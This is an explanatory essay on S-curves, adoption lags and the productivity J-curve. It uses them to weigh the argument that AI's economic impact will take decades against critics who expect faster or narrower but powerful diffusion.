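# Diffusion lags and S-curves in the argument that AI's economic impact will be slow

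## How technologies have spread: S-curves, adoption lags and what they measure

Diffusion is the process by which a technology spreads through an economy and organisations, habits and rules adjust to it. Economists have measured it since the 1950s for hybrid seed, steamships, electricity, computers and about a hundred other technologies. Use has tended to rise along an S-shaped curve, often starting decades after the invention. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, among others, infer from this record that artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy over decades even if its abilities grow quickly. Their critics think that AI will spread faster, or need not spread widely to matter. Much of the dispute depends on what the historical figures measure, because people often cite them as evidence of something else.

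Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider process that these decisions add up to. Deployment means only that a supplier has made the technology available. A phone company that puts up masts has deployed a network, even if nobody buys a handset. Economists distinguish the extensive margin, how many use a technology, from the intensive margin, how much each user uses it. On the extensive margin, a firm with one computer and a firm with a computer on every desk each count as one adopter.

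### Hybrid corn and the logistic curve

The classic study concerns American corn. In the 1930s seed companies began to sell hybrid seed, which breeders produce by crossing specially selected inbred lines, and which yielded perhaps 15 to 20 percent more than the older varieties. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, took the share of corn acreage that farmers planted with hybrids each year, in 31 states and in 132 crop reporting districts within them, and fitted to each series a logistic curve:

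P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P(t) is the share of acreage in year t, and K is the ceiling, where the curve flattens out. The slope, b, sets how fast the share rises, and a shifts the whole curve earlier or later. Growth in any year is proportional both to the share already reached and to the distance left to the ceiling. It is therefore slow at first, fastest when P is half of K, and slow again as P approaches K.

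The curve never reaches zero, so it has no natural starting point. Griliches used the date when hybrids passed 10 percent of the ceiling as the origin. To estimate the slope, he rearranged the formula as ln(P / (K − P)) = a + bt, which turns the S into a straight line. On that line, 12 percent of the ceiling is at about −2 and 88 percent is at about +2. Adoption therefore takes four years to go from 12 to 88 percent if the slope is 1.0, and eight years if it is 0.5.

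Iowa's adoption curve had a slope of 1.02, and the state went from 6 percent hybrid corn in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940. Alabama's slope was 0.51. The starting dates differed even more. Griliches (1960) reported in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that parts of Iowa reached 10 percent in 1936 and parts of Alabama only after 1948.

The curves fit very well, with an R² (the share of variation the curve accounts for) of 0.95 or more in most districts. Griliches advised treating these figures with caution, because he had dropped the observations below 5 and above 95 percent of the ceiling and had found each ceiling by eye, trying values on logistic graph paper until the points fell on a line. He called the curve a "summary device", and his method is a reasonable way to summarise a change that has largely run its course, which is different from forecasting one.

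Alabama was twelve years behind mostly because it had no suitable hybrids to adopt. A hybrid suited to Iowa's growing season was no use in the Deep South, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region. Griliches described hybrid corn as "an invention of a method of inventing". Good southern hybrids appeared only in the mid-1940s, partly because seed companies went first to where they expected to sell the most seed, and partly because the southern experiment stations had produced little of importance until then.

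Once seed was on sale, adoption was faster in some areas than in others, and Griliches attributed most of the difference to profit. The percentage gain in yield was about the same everywhere, so farmers on rich land gained more bushels per acre than farmers on poor land, and those with more acres gained more in total. The gain per acre and the number of acres per farm explained a large part of the variation in slopes and much of the variation in ceilings. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrids levelled off at 30 to 60 percent of acreage because they were not profitable on much of the land.

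In a 1961 study, the economist Edwin Mansfield examined how twelve innovations spread in coal, steel, brewing and railroads. The time it took for half of the larger firms to adopt an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years, with a mean of 7.8 (Stokey, 2020, *Technology Diffusion*). Innovations spread faster when they were more profitable and slower when they required a large investment relative to the firm's assets.

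Tractors were on the American market by 1910 but hardly spread before 1920, and they took until about 1960 to displace the horse. This delay long puzzled economists. Stokey reports work by Manuelli and Seshadri that explains much of it by wages. Farm labour was cheap until the mid-1930s, so a labour-saving machine saved little. Wages then rose sharply, and tractors spread quickly because they saved farmers more money, not because people had overcome a fixed slowness to adopt new technology.

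Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, questions the profit explanation for corn, using field trials from the 1920s and 1930s. Hybrids nearly always gave the higher yield, but Sutch argues that in 1936 they still had no clear economic advantage. On this account, the first adopters responded to a promotional campaign by the US Department of Agriculture, whose head, Henry Wallace, had founded the leading hybrid seed company. The droughts of 1934 and 1936 then persuaded many others, by showing that one of the new hybrids could withstand them. Because this evidence comes from Iowa in the early years, it is a serious objection to Griliches's account of how adoption started, but a weaker one to his account of why Alabama's curve was half as steep.

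*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), lists several mechanisms that economists have proposed to explain the S-curve. In "epidemic" models, people adopt a technology as they learn from those who already have. In "rank" models, everyone may be perfectly informed, but firms differ in size and skills, and each waits until adoption is profitable for it. Both kinds of model produce an S-curve, so a forecaster cannot tell from a good logistic fit what is slowing adoption, or whether the same thing will slow the next technology.

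### Adoption lags across countries

Hybrid corn is one crop in one country. The figure people cite most often for how slowly technology spreads in general comes from Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, an interval called the adoption lag.

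Hardly any country has records of what share of its firms used steam power in a given year. The surviving records give quantities, such as tonnage of steamships, kilowatt-hours of electricity or numbers of computers. A draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn 2008) sets out in full the method for estimating a starting date from the bend in such a series. In the model, new versions of a technology keep arriving. The first few that a country takes up add a great deal to what it can produce, and later ones add less and less, so usage grows fast at first and then settles towards a steady trend. The equation captures this with the logarithm of the years since adoption began, which contributes ten times as much extra growth five years in as fifty years in. If a country's series is still bending sharply, the country must have started recently.

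The level of usage does not affect the estimated starting dates, because a separate constant for each country absorbs it. For steam and motor ships, those dates are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria, with lags counted from an American patent of 1788.

For a little under a third of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data, the procedure implausibly dated adoption to more than ten years before the invention. Comin and Hobijn discarded these and the imprecise estimates, which left 836. In the draft, the mean lag is 47 years, the median 35 and the standard deviation 39. The standard deviation is nearly as large as the mean, and the median is well below it, which suggests that the mean does not describe a typical case. Ships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the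 internet took less than 15 years.

The mean also gives Nigeria's steamships the same weight as America's, so it is a poor guide to a leading economy. The draft's estimates for the United States are far shorter:

| Technology | Year of invention | Mean lag, all countries (years) | Lag in the United States (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 25 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 2 |
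| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 20 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 15 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 8 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 5 |

The lag also doesn't measure the time to saturation. It ends roughly where the climb starts, and Griliches's slope separately measures how long the climb then takes. The invention of electricity is dated to 1882, when the first commercial power station opened in New York, yet the United States still gets a lag of 20 years. This is because the lag is calculated from the starting date that best fits the later data. In the model's terms, it is how far a country runs behind the newest version of the technology.

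The 45-year lag measures adoption and excludes any further delay while firms learn to use a machine well after buying it. Comin and Hobijn did not observe productivity gains from each technology. They put the lags into a growth model, which implied that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries. The figure is therefore too short to serve as the time until productivity rises, though it is too long for another purpose, and it cannot simply be used as a forecast for AI in America.

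The lags have also been shrinking. In the 2008 draft, a technology invented ten years later than another reaches countries 4.3 years faster on average. Comin and Hobijn write that the trend "cannot go on forever", though it had held for two centuries. The trend is important to the case that AI will spread quickly.

Part of the recent shortening, however, looks like a product of the sample. The data stop in 2003, and countries with ten or fewer annual observations are excluded, which removes slow adopters of recent technologies. For the internet, dated to 1983, a country had to have started by about 1993 to be included, so no measured lag could be much longer than ten years. For mobile phones, dated to 1973, the limit was about twenty. The longest lags in the draft are 11 and 20 years, almost exactly at those limits. The sample cannot be the whole explanation, because the trend is nearly as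 steep among technologies invented before 1950, where the cut-off has little effect.

Fink and colleagues have since extended the series to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding mobile networks, solar and wind power and electric cars. The mean lag is 41 years. Recent technologies are not always adopted quickly. Fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks have the shortest lag, at 2 years, but electric cars took 37 years and solar power took 56.

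But these lags are measured from different kinds of events. The lag for 4G starts with its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, the one for electric cars with a General Motors prototype of 1973, and the one for solar power with a laboratory cell of 1954. The 4G data also count the people who live within reach of a network, so they measure deployment rather than adoption. Any estimate of AI's lag would also depend on the starting date chosen, which could change the result by decades.

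### Intensity of use

Whether a technology's spread follows an S-curve depends on what is measured. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (2006), Comin, Hobijn and Rovito assembled data on about 115 technologies in over 150 countries and found that diffusion is not logistic once the measure includes the intensive margin, or how much each adopter uses the technology. The share of firms with a computer cannot exceed 100 percent, but the number of computers per firm can keep rising after every firm has one. Usage can also fall, as American telegraph traffic did when better means of communication came along.

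Almost no farmer planted all of his corn land with hybrids in the first year. Most tried a small plot and expanded later, so Griliches's acreage figures reflect both how many farmers adopted hybrids and how much of their land they planted with them. The figures still trace an S-curve because land is finite, whereas there is no such limit on how much computation a firm can use.

Adoption lags and intensity of use can move in opposite directions. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri Ferrer, 2013) estimated both for 25 technologies in 132 countries. In its framework, a late start shifts a country's usage curve to the right, and light use shifts it down. Lags have converged. Indonesia's curve for steam and motor ships runs 131 years behind Britain's, while Vietnam's curve for computers runs only 11 years behind America's. But the gap in intensity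 has grown. Relative to the size of the economy, use in the same pairs of countries differed by a factor of about 2.5 for ships and about 5 for computers. A growth model that included both trends reproduced 80 percent of the widening of the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

That last figure comes from a fairly stylised simulation, but the underlying point does not depend on it. A technology can arrive early, reach nearly everyone and still do little for output where people use it lightly. The update by Fink and colleagues finds the same divergence for technologies invented before 1990, with developing economies using technologies on average at 53 percent of the intensity of advanced ones. It finds a reversal for mobile networks, with 4G at 135 percent. But the 4G series measures coverage, so it is weak evidence of how much people use their phones.

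### Forecasting from the start of a curve

Suppose 5 percent of firms use some technology in year 0 and 10 percent in year 2. Three forecasters accept these figures and agree that adoption will follow a logistic curve. They disagree only about the ceiling. One puts it at 30 percent of firms, another at 60 percent and the third at 100 percent.

In logistic growth, the ratio of current users to eventual users who have not yet adopted, P / (K − P), grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. With a ceiling of 30 percent, the ratio rises from 5/25 to 10/20 in two years, a factor of 2.5. Three more two-year steps bring it to about 7.8 in year 8, when 27 percent of firms are users. The two-year factor is 2.2 with a ceiling of 60 percent and 2.1 with a ceiling of 100 percent.

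| Year | Ceiling 30% | Ceiling 60% | Ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| 6 | 23 | 30 | 33 |
| 8 | 27 | 41 | 51 |

In year 4 the forecasts are still close enough for ordinary survey error to hide the difference, but by year 8 the highest is nearly twice the lowest. The forecast with the lowest ceiling has the steepest curve, at 0.46 against 0.37 for the one with the highest, because it has to level off sooner. An early slope therefore means little unless the forecaster also states the ceiling, and early data contain almost no information about the ceiling. Griliches could read his ceilings off the graph because the change was nearly complete in most of the country.

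Griliches wrote in 1960 that the ceiling on hybrid corn adoption was "not unique or constant", and he expected it to shift with better hybrids and a better market for corn. In 1957 he had put the ceiling at 53 percent of acreage in Louisiana and 60 percent in Mississippi, but by 1960 he expected the South as a whole to settle at roughly 70 to 80 percent. The hybrids also kept improving. Sutch reproduces the results of a field trial in which Pioneer Hi-Bred, Wallace's old company, planted side by side 41 of its popular hybrids introduced from 1934 to 1989. Yields rose by an average of 1.16 bushels per acre for each later year of introduction.

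## The case that AI's economic impact will take decades

The best-known argument for a slow impact is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. They rely less on average adoption lags, such as those Comin and Hobijn measured, than on what has to happen before a new capability raises output.

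### From capability to impact

The account has four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, the type of system behind today's chatbots. Companies turn it into products, which Narayanan and Kapoor call innovation. Adoption and diffusion follow. Each stage has a speed limit, their term for a constraint that slows the passage from capability to economic impact. Narayanan used software as the example in slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*:

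| Stage | Example from software | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | Code editors with built-in AI | Models are less reliable than their test scores suggest, and much of the knowledge a product needs is unwritten |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Users have to learn what the tool is good for and how to use it safely |
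| Diffusion | Software tailored to each person or team | Firms have to reorganise, and laws and norms have to change |

Narayanan acknowledges that the last example is speculative. The limit on invention matters least to the argument. AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of current systems, for decades, but Narayanan and Kapoor say their case holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

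Product builders face a gap between capability and reliability. If an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, scores 70 percent on a test, a firm can hand it the tasks it always completes, but somebody has to check everything if it fails unpredictably three times in ten on every kind of task. In a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan reported tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points, on measures such as whether an agent gets the same result twice and whether it can detect its own failures. Unlike the later limits, this one is largely a property of the models, so better models could remove it.

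Better models would help less with unwritten knowledge. Firms have never written down much of what they know, so a developer has to release a product, see where it fails and improve it. The developer may have to repeat this in each industry and sometimes in each firm, since many customers will not share their data. Innovation and adoption therefore depend on each other. This feedback loop is the core of the argument because much of it takes place in workplaces, at the speed of the people there. An AI system that could pick up a firm's unwritten knowledge in a few days would undercut the argument.

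Users also take time to change their habits. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 but it assisted with at most 3.5 percent of work hours.

Organisations and laws are the slowest to change, partly because many people have to agree. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks are plain. A new medical treatment often needs clinical trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, no matter how quickly a computer finds the molecule. But law can also speed diffusion. In 2000 a US law made electronic signatures valid and helped online commerce grow, and clear federal rules for small drones in 2016 led to a rapid rise in their use.

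How much the law slows AI's spread is partly a political choice. Narayanan and Kapoor want strict rules for dangerous uses, and they describe their view as both a prediction and a prescription. If governments quickly allowed AI into medicine or transport, part of their forecast could fail even if their explanation of what slows AI's spread was right.

### High-stakes uses

Much of their direct evidence about AI comes from decisions in which errors have serious consequences. They and their colleagues had earlier listed about 50 applications of "predictive optimization", in which software predicts a person's behaviour or fate and an institution acts on the prediction. The software might predict whether a defendant will reoffend, a child will be maltreated or a customer will make an insurance claim. Most of the applications used regression, a statistical technique many decades old, with a small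 set of hand-picked variables. More complex methods were rare, and none used transformers, the design behind large language models.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that diffusion in these fields lags decades behind innovation, mainly because institutions cannot easily check how a complex model will behave before they rely on it. Another possible reason is that complex models predict these outcomes little better than simple ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that chance limits what any method can predict in many areas. If that is true of reoffending, a court that keeps its old regression is like the farmers in dry parts of Nebraska for whom, in Griliches's account, hybrid corn was unprofitable. Its choice would then be weak evidence of how fast it would adopt a clearly better model.

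Their second case is a tool from Epic, a hospital software supplier, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the model was partly detecting that a doctor suspected an infection. The failure is a good reason for hospitals to be cautious, but it is odd evidence that they are slow to adopt AI, because they were already using the tool when it failed.

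Safety risks can slow AI development, as they did with self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed driving in harder conditions, which produced better data. This took more than two decades because each round put people at risk, so developers could expand testing only gradually. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were criticising resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans". If the cars are safer, the main obstacles are now law and public acceptance, as the four-stage account would predict.

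Most office work carries no comparable danger, however. The case for slow change there depends on the history of earlier technologies, above all electricity.

### Electrification and the productivity J-curve

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric power source but left the rest of the factory as it was, and they gained little. Electric power could go wherever a machine needed it, so machines no longer had to be arranged around the belts, but owners benefited from this only after they redesigned their factories around the production line. Workers had more autonomy in the new factories, which required different hiring and training, and firms had to work out all these changes by experiment.

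In a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David described how electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Edison opened a power station in 1882. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws on this paper.

Those 40 years include more than reorganisation, because they start with the first power station, before a typical factory could buy cheap electricity. Comin and Hobijn's adoption lag for electricity in the United States was 20 years, which suggests that about half of the period passed before adoption was properly under way. AI reaches its users over computers and networks they already have, so this part of the delay should be much shorter. The redesign of factories is the closer parallel, and by this rough estimate it took nearer 20 years than 40. That is still decades, but it is only one case, and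 the time depended on how long people took to work out how to design a good electric factory.

Economists call the general version of this mechanism the productivity J-curve. Suppose 100 people in a factory make 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them stop making units and instead redesign the plant and retrain the others. Output falls to 90 with the same number of workers, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. The ten are doing valuable work, but official statistics mostly don't count such work as output. In the third year, the 100 workers make 115 units. Productivity is now 15 percent above where it started and 28 percent above its low point, and a graph of it looks roughly like a J. Measured productivity growth is too low during the redesign and too high afterwards, because part of the later gain is a return on an unrecorded investment.

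In a whole economy, firms reorganise at different times, so the dip may show up only as slower growth. The J-curve gives a reason to expect a delay even after firms have adopted a technology, but not an estimate of how long it will last. Productivity may also be flat because the technology is of little use or because few people are using it. To tell these explanations apart, an economist would need evidence of the hidden investment, such as the hours staff spend on redesign and retraining. In his July 2026 keynote, published in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan said that this kind of adaptation takes decades and had not really started, even in software. If so, most of the investment in reorganising for AI is still to come.

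### What would count against the thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's impact to be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly, and they do not predict that progress will stall. They therefore do not treat a disappointing model as support for their thesis or a breakthrough as evidence against it. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest in their essay surged, which they called "strange" in a guide to their views in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*.

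They also write that the thesis seems "almost tautological" to many readers who share its causal picture. That is fair for the causal chain, since hardly anyone denies that a capability has to pass through products and users before it changes output. But it does not follow that this will take decades, because every stage could be short. The timescale is a separate claim that evidence can count against.

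Narayanan and Kapoor have named one such piece of evidence. In November 2025 they and the *AI 2027* team published a joint statement in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027* forecasts that AI will radically transform the world within a decade. Both sides define "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best people, and faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if anyone develops and deploys such systems within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. This is a real commitment, but the test comes late, because the dispute would be over by the time such systems were in wide use.

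Their account implies some earlier tests. Evidence against it would include many firms making large gains by adding AI to existing jobs without reorganising, since that approach failed with electric power. Rapid adoption in high-stakes work would also count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no examples of this, even in unregulated areas, and that the adoption rate of new applications was a key figure to watch. Software is another test, because programmers adopted AI early. If most software companies had reorganised their work around AI by 2030, the slowest stage would have taken a few years rather than decades.

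Ordinary growth and employment figures today are much weaker evidence of a slow impact than they seem, because both sides of the debate predicted a normal economy in 2026. In the Asterisk statement, both sides expect the world of early 2029 to look basically like that of 2025, with people still doing most jobs. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

The thesis also depends more on AI progress than Narayanan and Kapoor's main statements suggest. Many forecasts of rapid change rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In the text of their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that this would not overcome obstacles outside the laboratory. In a footnote, they add that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong" if AI achieves self-improvement. Narayanan repeated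 the condition in July 2026, saying that the framework holds unless some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes future impacts very different from past ones.

If the speed of AI research does not matter, self-improvement could matter only by changing what AI can do outside the laboratory, for example by producing systems that learn a firm's unwritten knowledge or plan its reorganisation themselves. Narayanan doubts that it would. He expects near-term self-improvement to help most with qualities that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and much less with creativity. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues still held that the pace of AI's impact would depend more on human and organisational change than on capabilities. But they also announced plans to measure progress towards self-improvement, as an early warning of AI's potential impacts.

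### Others who expect a slow impact

The trading firm Citadel Securities reached a similar conclusion for partly different reasons. In February 2026 Citrini Research and Alap Shah published a scenario in which, by June 2028, AI has pushed American unemployment to 10.2 percent and share prices have fallen by 38 percent. The strategist Frank Flight wrote Citadel's reply, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), according to Fortune (2026). His main point is that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption." AI may speed up its own improvement, he argues, but firms still face integration costs, regulation and diminishing returns, so adoption will follow an S-curve and level off.

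The S-curve argument is weak because the curve's shape doesn't determine whether the steep part lasts three years or thirty, and the ceiling is still unknown.

Flight's argument from cost is stronger. Replacing white-collar workers would take orders of magnitude more computing than AI uses now. Rapid automation would raise the demand for computing and so its price, and firms would keep a person on any task where the computing cost more. *The Economics of Intelligence*, a follow-up that April (Flight, 2026), located the constraint in scarce computing and electric power rather than in the ability of the models. More data centres and cheaper chips would ease this limit, but would do little to speed up the organisational change that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise.

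In *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a reply to Citadel, Offsetting Behaviour accepts that established institutions adopt slowly but questions whether they would survive. If new firms that use AI well are far more productive, they could take the market from slow adopters. Surveys might then show few workers relying heavily on AI even as those workers' firms captured a large share of sales. Electrification does not rule this out, because builders of new factories could design them around electric power from the start. Slow adoption by incumbents is therefore a good reason to expect slow change only where newcomers cannot easily replace them, as in hospitals or government.

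The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) wrote in May, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, that the "normal" view fitted much of the evidence. Three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. Both camps expected this, so it supports the slow view mainly against people who had predicted mass unemployment by now.

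Thompson does not extend this agreement to AI's dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) answered him two weeks later in *AI as Normal Technology* and summarised the dispute. Thompson thinks AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee, for instance in cyberattacks or biology, and that this justifies extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose such restrictions, but they do not claim that slow diffusion, on which their argument about jobs depends, will contain these dangers. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

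Their reason is that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Somebody who uses AI to break into a bank's computers does not have to retrain a workforce, redesign a workflow or wait for a regulator. The 2025 essay also leaves out military uses. The speed limits therefore apply to effects that depend on organisations adopting AI. A serious attack could damage the economy soon after the capability appeared, even if few firms were using AI.

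## The case that AI will spread faster, or need not spread widely

Narayanan and Kapoor's critics dispute their use of history in two ways. Some think the record points to fast adoption, because lags have been shrinking and people already use AI at work without waiting for their institutions. Others accept that electricity took decades to spread but deny that it is a guide to AI, either because AI could do whole jobs or because a few powerful users could change the world with it on their own.

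### Shrinking lags

In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, adoption lags were 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. The mean lag for the internet, which they date to 1983, was eight years. If lags had kept falling at that rate, they would have reached zero in about 2002, and a technology from 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, would have a lag of minus nine years. A lag cannot be negative, so the trend cannot be a straight line. A forecaster could assume instead that lags shrink by a constant proportion. They fell from 57 years for electricity to eight for the internet, halving about every 36 years. At that rate, a technology from 2022 would have a lag of just under four years.

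The trend points to a lag close to zero. But Comin and Hobijn warned that the trend "cannot go on forever", and the limits of their sample probably make the internet's lag look too short. A short lag would also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, which mostly concerns what happens after a country starts to use a technology.

Data on how quickly use grows are therefore more relevant. In 2025 *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared ChatGPT with household technologies such as electricity, the telephone and the microwave oven. It calculated how long each of these older technologies had taken to reach 10, 30, 50 and 70 percent of American homes. The time to 70 percent fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000, but the time to 10 percent did not fall. Extending these trends to 2022 gives about 8 years to reach 10 percent and 10.5 to reach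 30 percent. Weekly use of ChatGPT reached 10 percent of Americans in just under two years and 30 percent about six months later.

Going from 10 to 30 percent takes two and a half years on the historical trend. ChatGPT's curve started early and was also about five times as steep over that range.

The comparison is rough because Epoch AI estimated American users from the American share of website visits and compared individuals with households. The mismatch probably understates ChatGPT's lead, since a household counts as an adopter even if only one member uses the technology. The starting date matters less than it did for solar power. Counting from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, adds about two years, but ChatGPT still beats the trend.

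Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people who cite rapid adoption often confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. In their guide in *AI as Normal Technology*, they give the example of OpenAI's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically after GPT-5 started choosing the model automatically. Some slow adoption comes from awkward product design, which a developer can fix in a single release.

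They also criticise a widely shared chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. Instagram is of little use until a user's friends join, Spotify was at first invitation-only, and Netflix charged a subscription for a limited catalogue. Two months is also only long enough for curious people to try something they have heard about. Threads, a social network from Instagram's owner, grew at least as fast and then disappointed.

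Narayanan and Kapoor add that ChatGPT took about another year to go from 100 to 200 million users, so its growth slowed sharply just after the chart ends. But by a different count that Epoch AI cites, the number of users grew 4.5-fold between January 2024 and April 2025, so the slowdown was not the top of the S-curve.

Surveys found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached 20 percent after three years. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a computer cost far more than a chatbot and that the figures don't measure hours of use. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, argues instead that computers are the wrong comparison because chatbots are more like search engines, smartphones and social media, which spread widely within years.

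Adoption still counts when a low price drives it. Tractors, too, spread once they saved farmers enough money. But how quickly people try a free website is poor evidence of how quickly firms will take steps that are still expensive, such as retraining staff.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI feels dramatically faster than earlier technologies, but they think diffusion itself is probably only "slightly faster". They attribute the feeling to people now having to decide about each new AI feature as soon as it appears. In the 1990s, a family might hear about the internet, try it at work and wait several years for computer prices to fall, so they had some practice by the time they paid for a connection.

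Even Epoch AI's account gave mixed evidence on how heavily people use AI. Paying subscribers fell from about 5.5 percent of ChatGPT users in January 2024 to 4 percent in April 2025. Yet OpenAI's systems processed 50 times as much text in October 2024 as in November 2023, while the number of users grew about threefold at most. That implies up to 20 times as much text per user, though longer answers may explain part of the increase. In September 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert still described AI as "a rounding error in everyday life" (Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*), though he expected a revolution that could last a century.

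In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor promised an in-depth analysis of the speed of diffusion, but it does not seem to have appeared. A year later, the list of their most important essays in *AI as Normal Technology* included none on that subject, and in November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues still listed the pace of diffusion among the things society needs evidence about. So far, Narayanan and Kapoor have replied mainly by objecting to other people's figures.

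### Use without institutional approval

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes the evidence from high-stakes uses. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the group argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked only at the most conservative institutions, whereas the most aggressive users will determine the speed of adoption. When a hospital buys a tool for predicting sepsis, its medical director spends long hours in meetings, pays the supplier millions of dollars, hires specialists to install it and sends the doctors for training. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion of a treatment plan can simply type in the plan. One member of the group, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, does this regularly.

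The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. According to another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year, although the public mostly heard about it when lawyers cited nonexistent cases. In a survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, 62 percent of respondents were already using AI to help write code. Errors did not always stop people from using AI. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its owner briefly took it offline, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions.

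Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most tasks are mundane even in risky professions. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11 percent in 2023 and 12 percent in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor consider asking for a second opinion sensible, because even an unreliable system can catch errors. They expect malpractice law and professional codes to stop doctors from handing the decision itself over to AI.

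The gap between 12 and 76 percent is too large for both figures to measure the same thing. A second opinion on a diagnosis is one specific use, while "clinical decisions" could include much smaller questions. Both figures also describe doctors using much weaker models than those of late 2026. The figures do support the AI Futures Project on one point, which is that doctors did not wait for hospitals to buy a system before using one.

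Whether bold users set the pace depends on how people divide the work. A bold firm that competes independently can take customers from cautious ones, but when a job passes through several stages, the slowest stage holds up the rest. Narayanan used software as an example in his July 2026 keynote in *AI as Normal Technology*. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the work, and the rest was deciding what to build, then testing, integrating and maintaining it. If AI eliminated the coding time but left the other stages unchanged, a team would finish a project in two thirds of the time. Its output would rise by 50 percent, a large gain but far short of tenfold.

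Narayanan thinks the stages of software development other than coding, such as planning and testing, may be growing. Similarly, AI makes it easier to file lawsuits, which creates more work for opposing lawyers. Many lawyers could therefore use AI heavily without clients getting much more for their money. In software, however, the gains would be larger if AI also learns to plan and test.

### AI that can do a whole job

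In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel dismissed diffusion lags as "cope for missing capabilities", meaning a comforting excuse for what AI could not yet do. He argued that if AI systems had the abilities of skilled people, firms would take them on as readily as they hire employees. He quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that experienced, entrepreneurial immigrants join an economy immediately.

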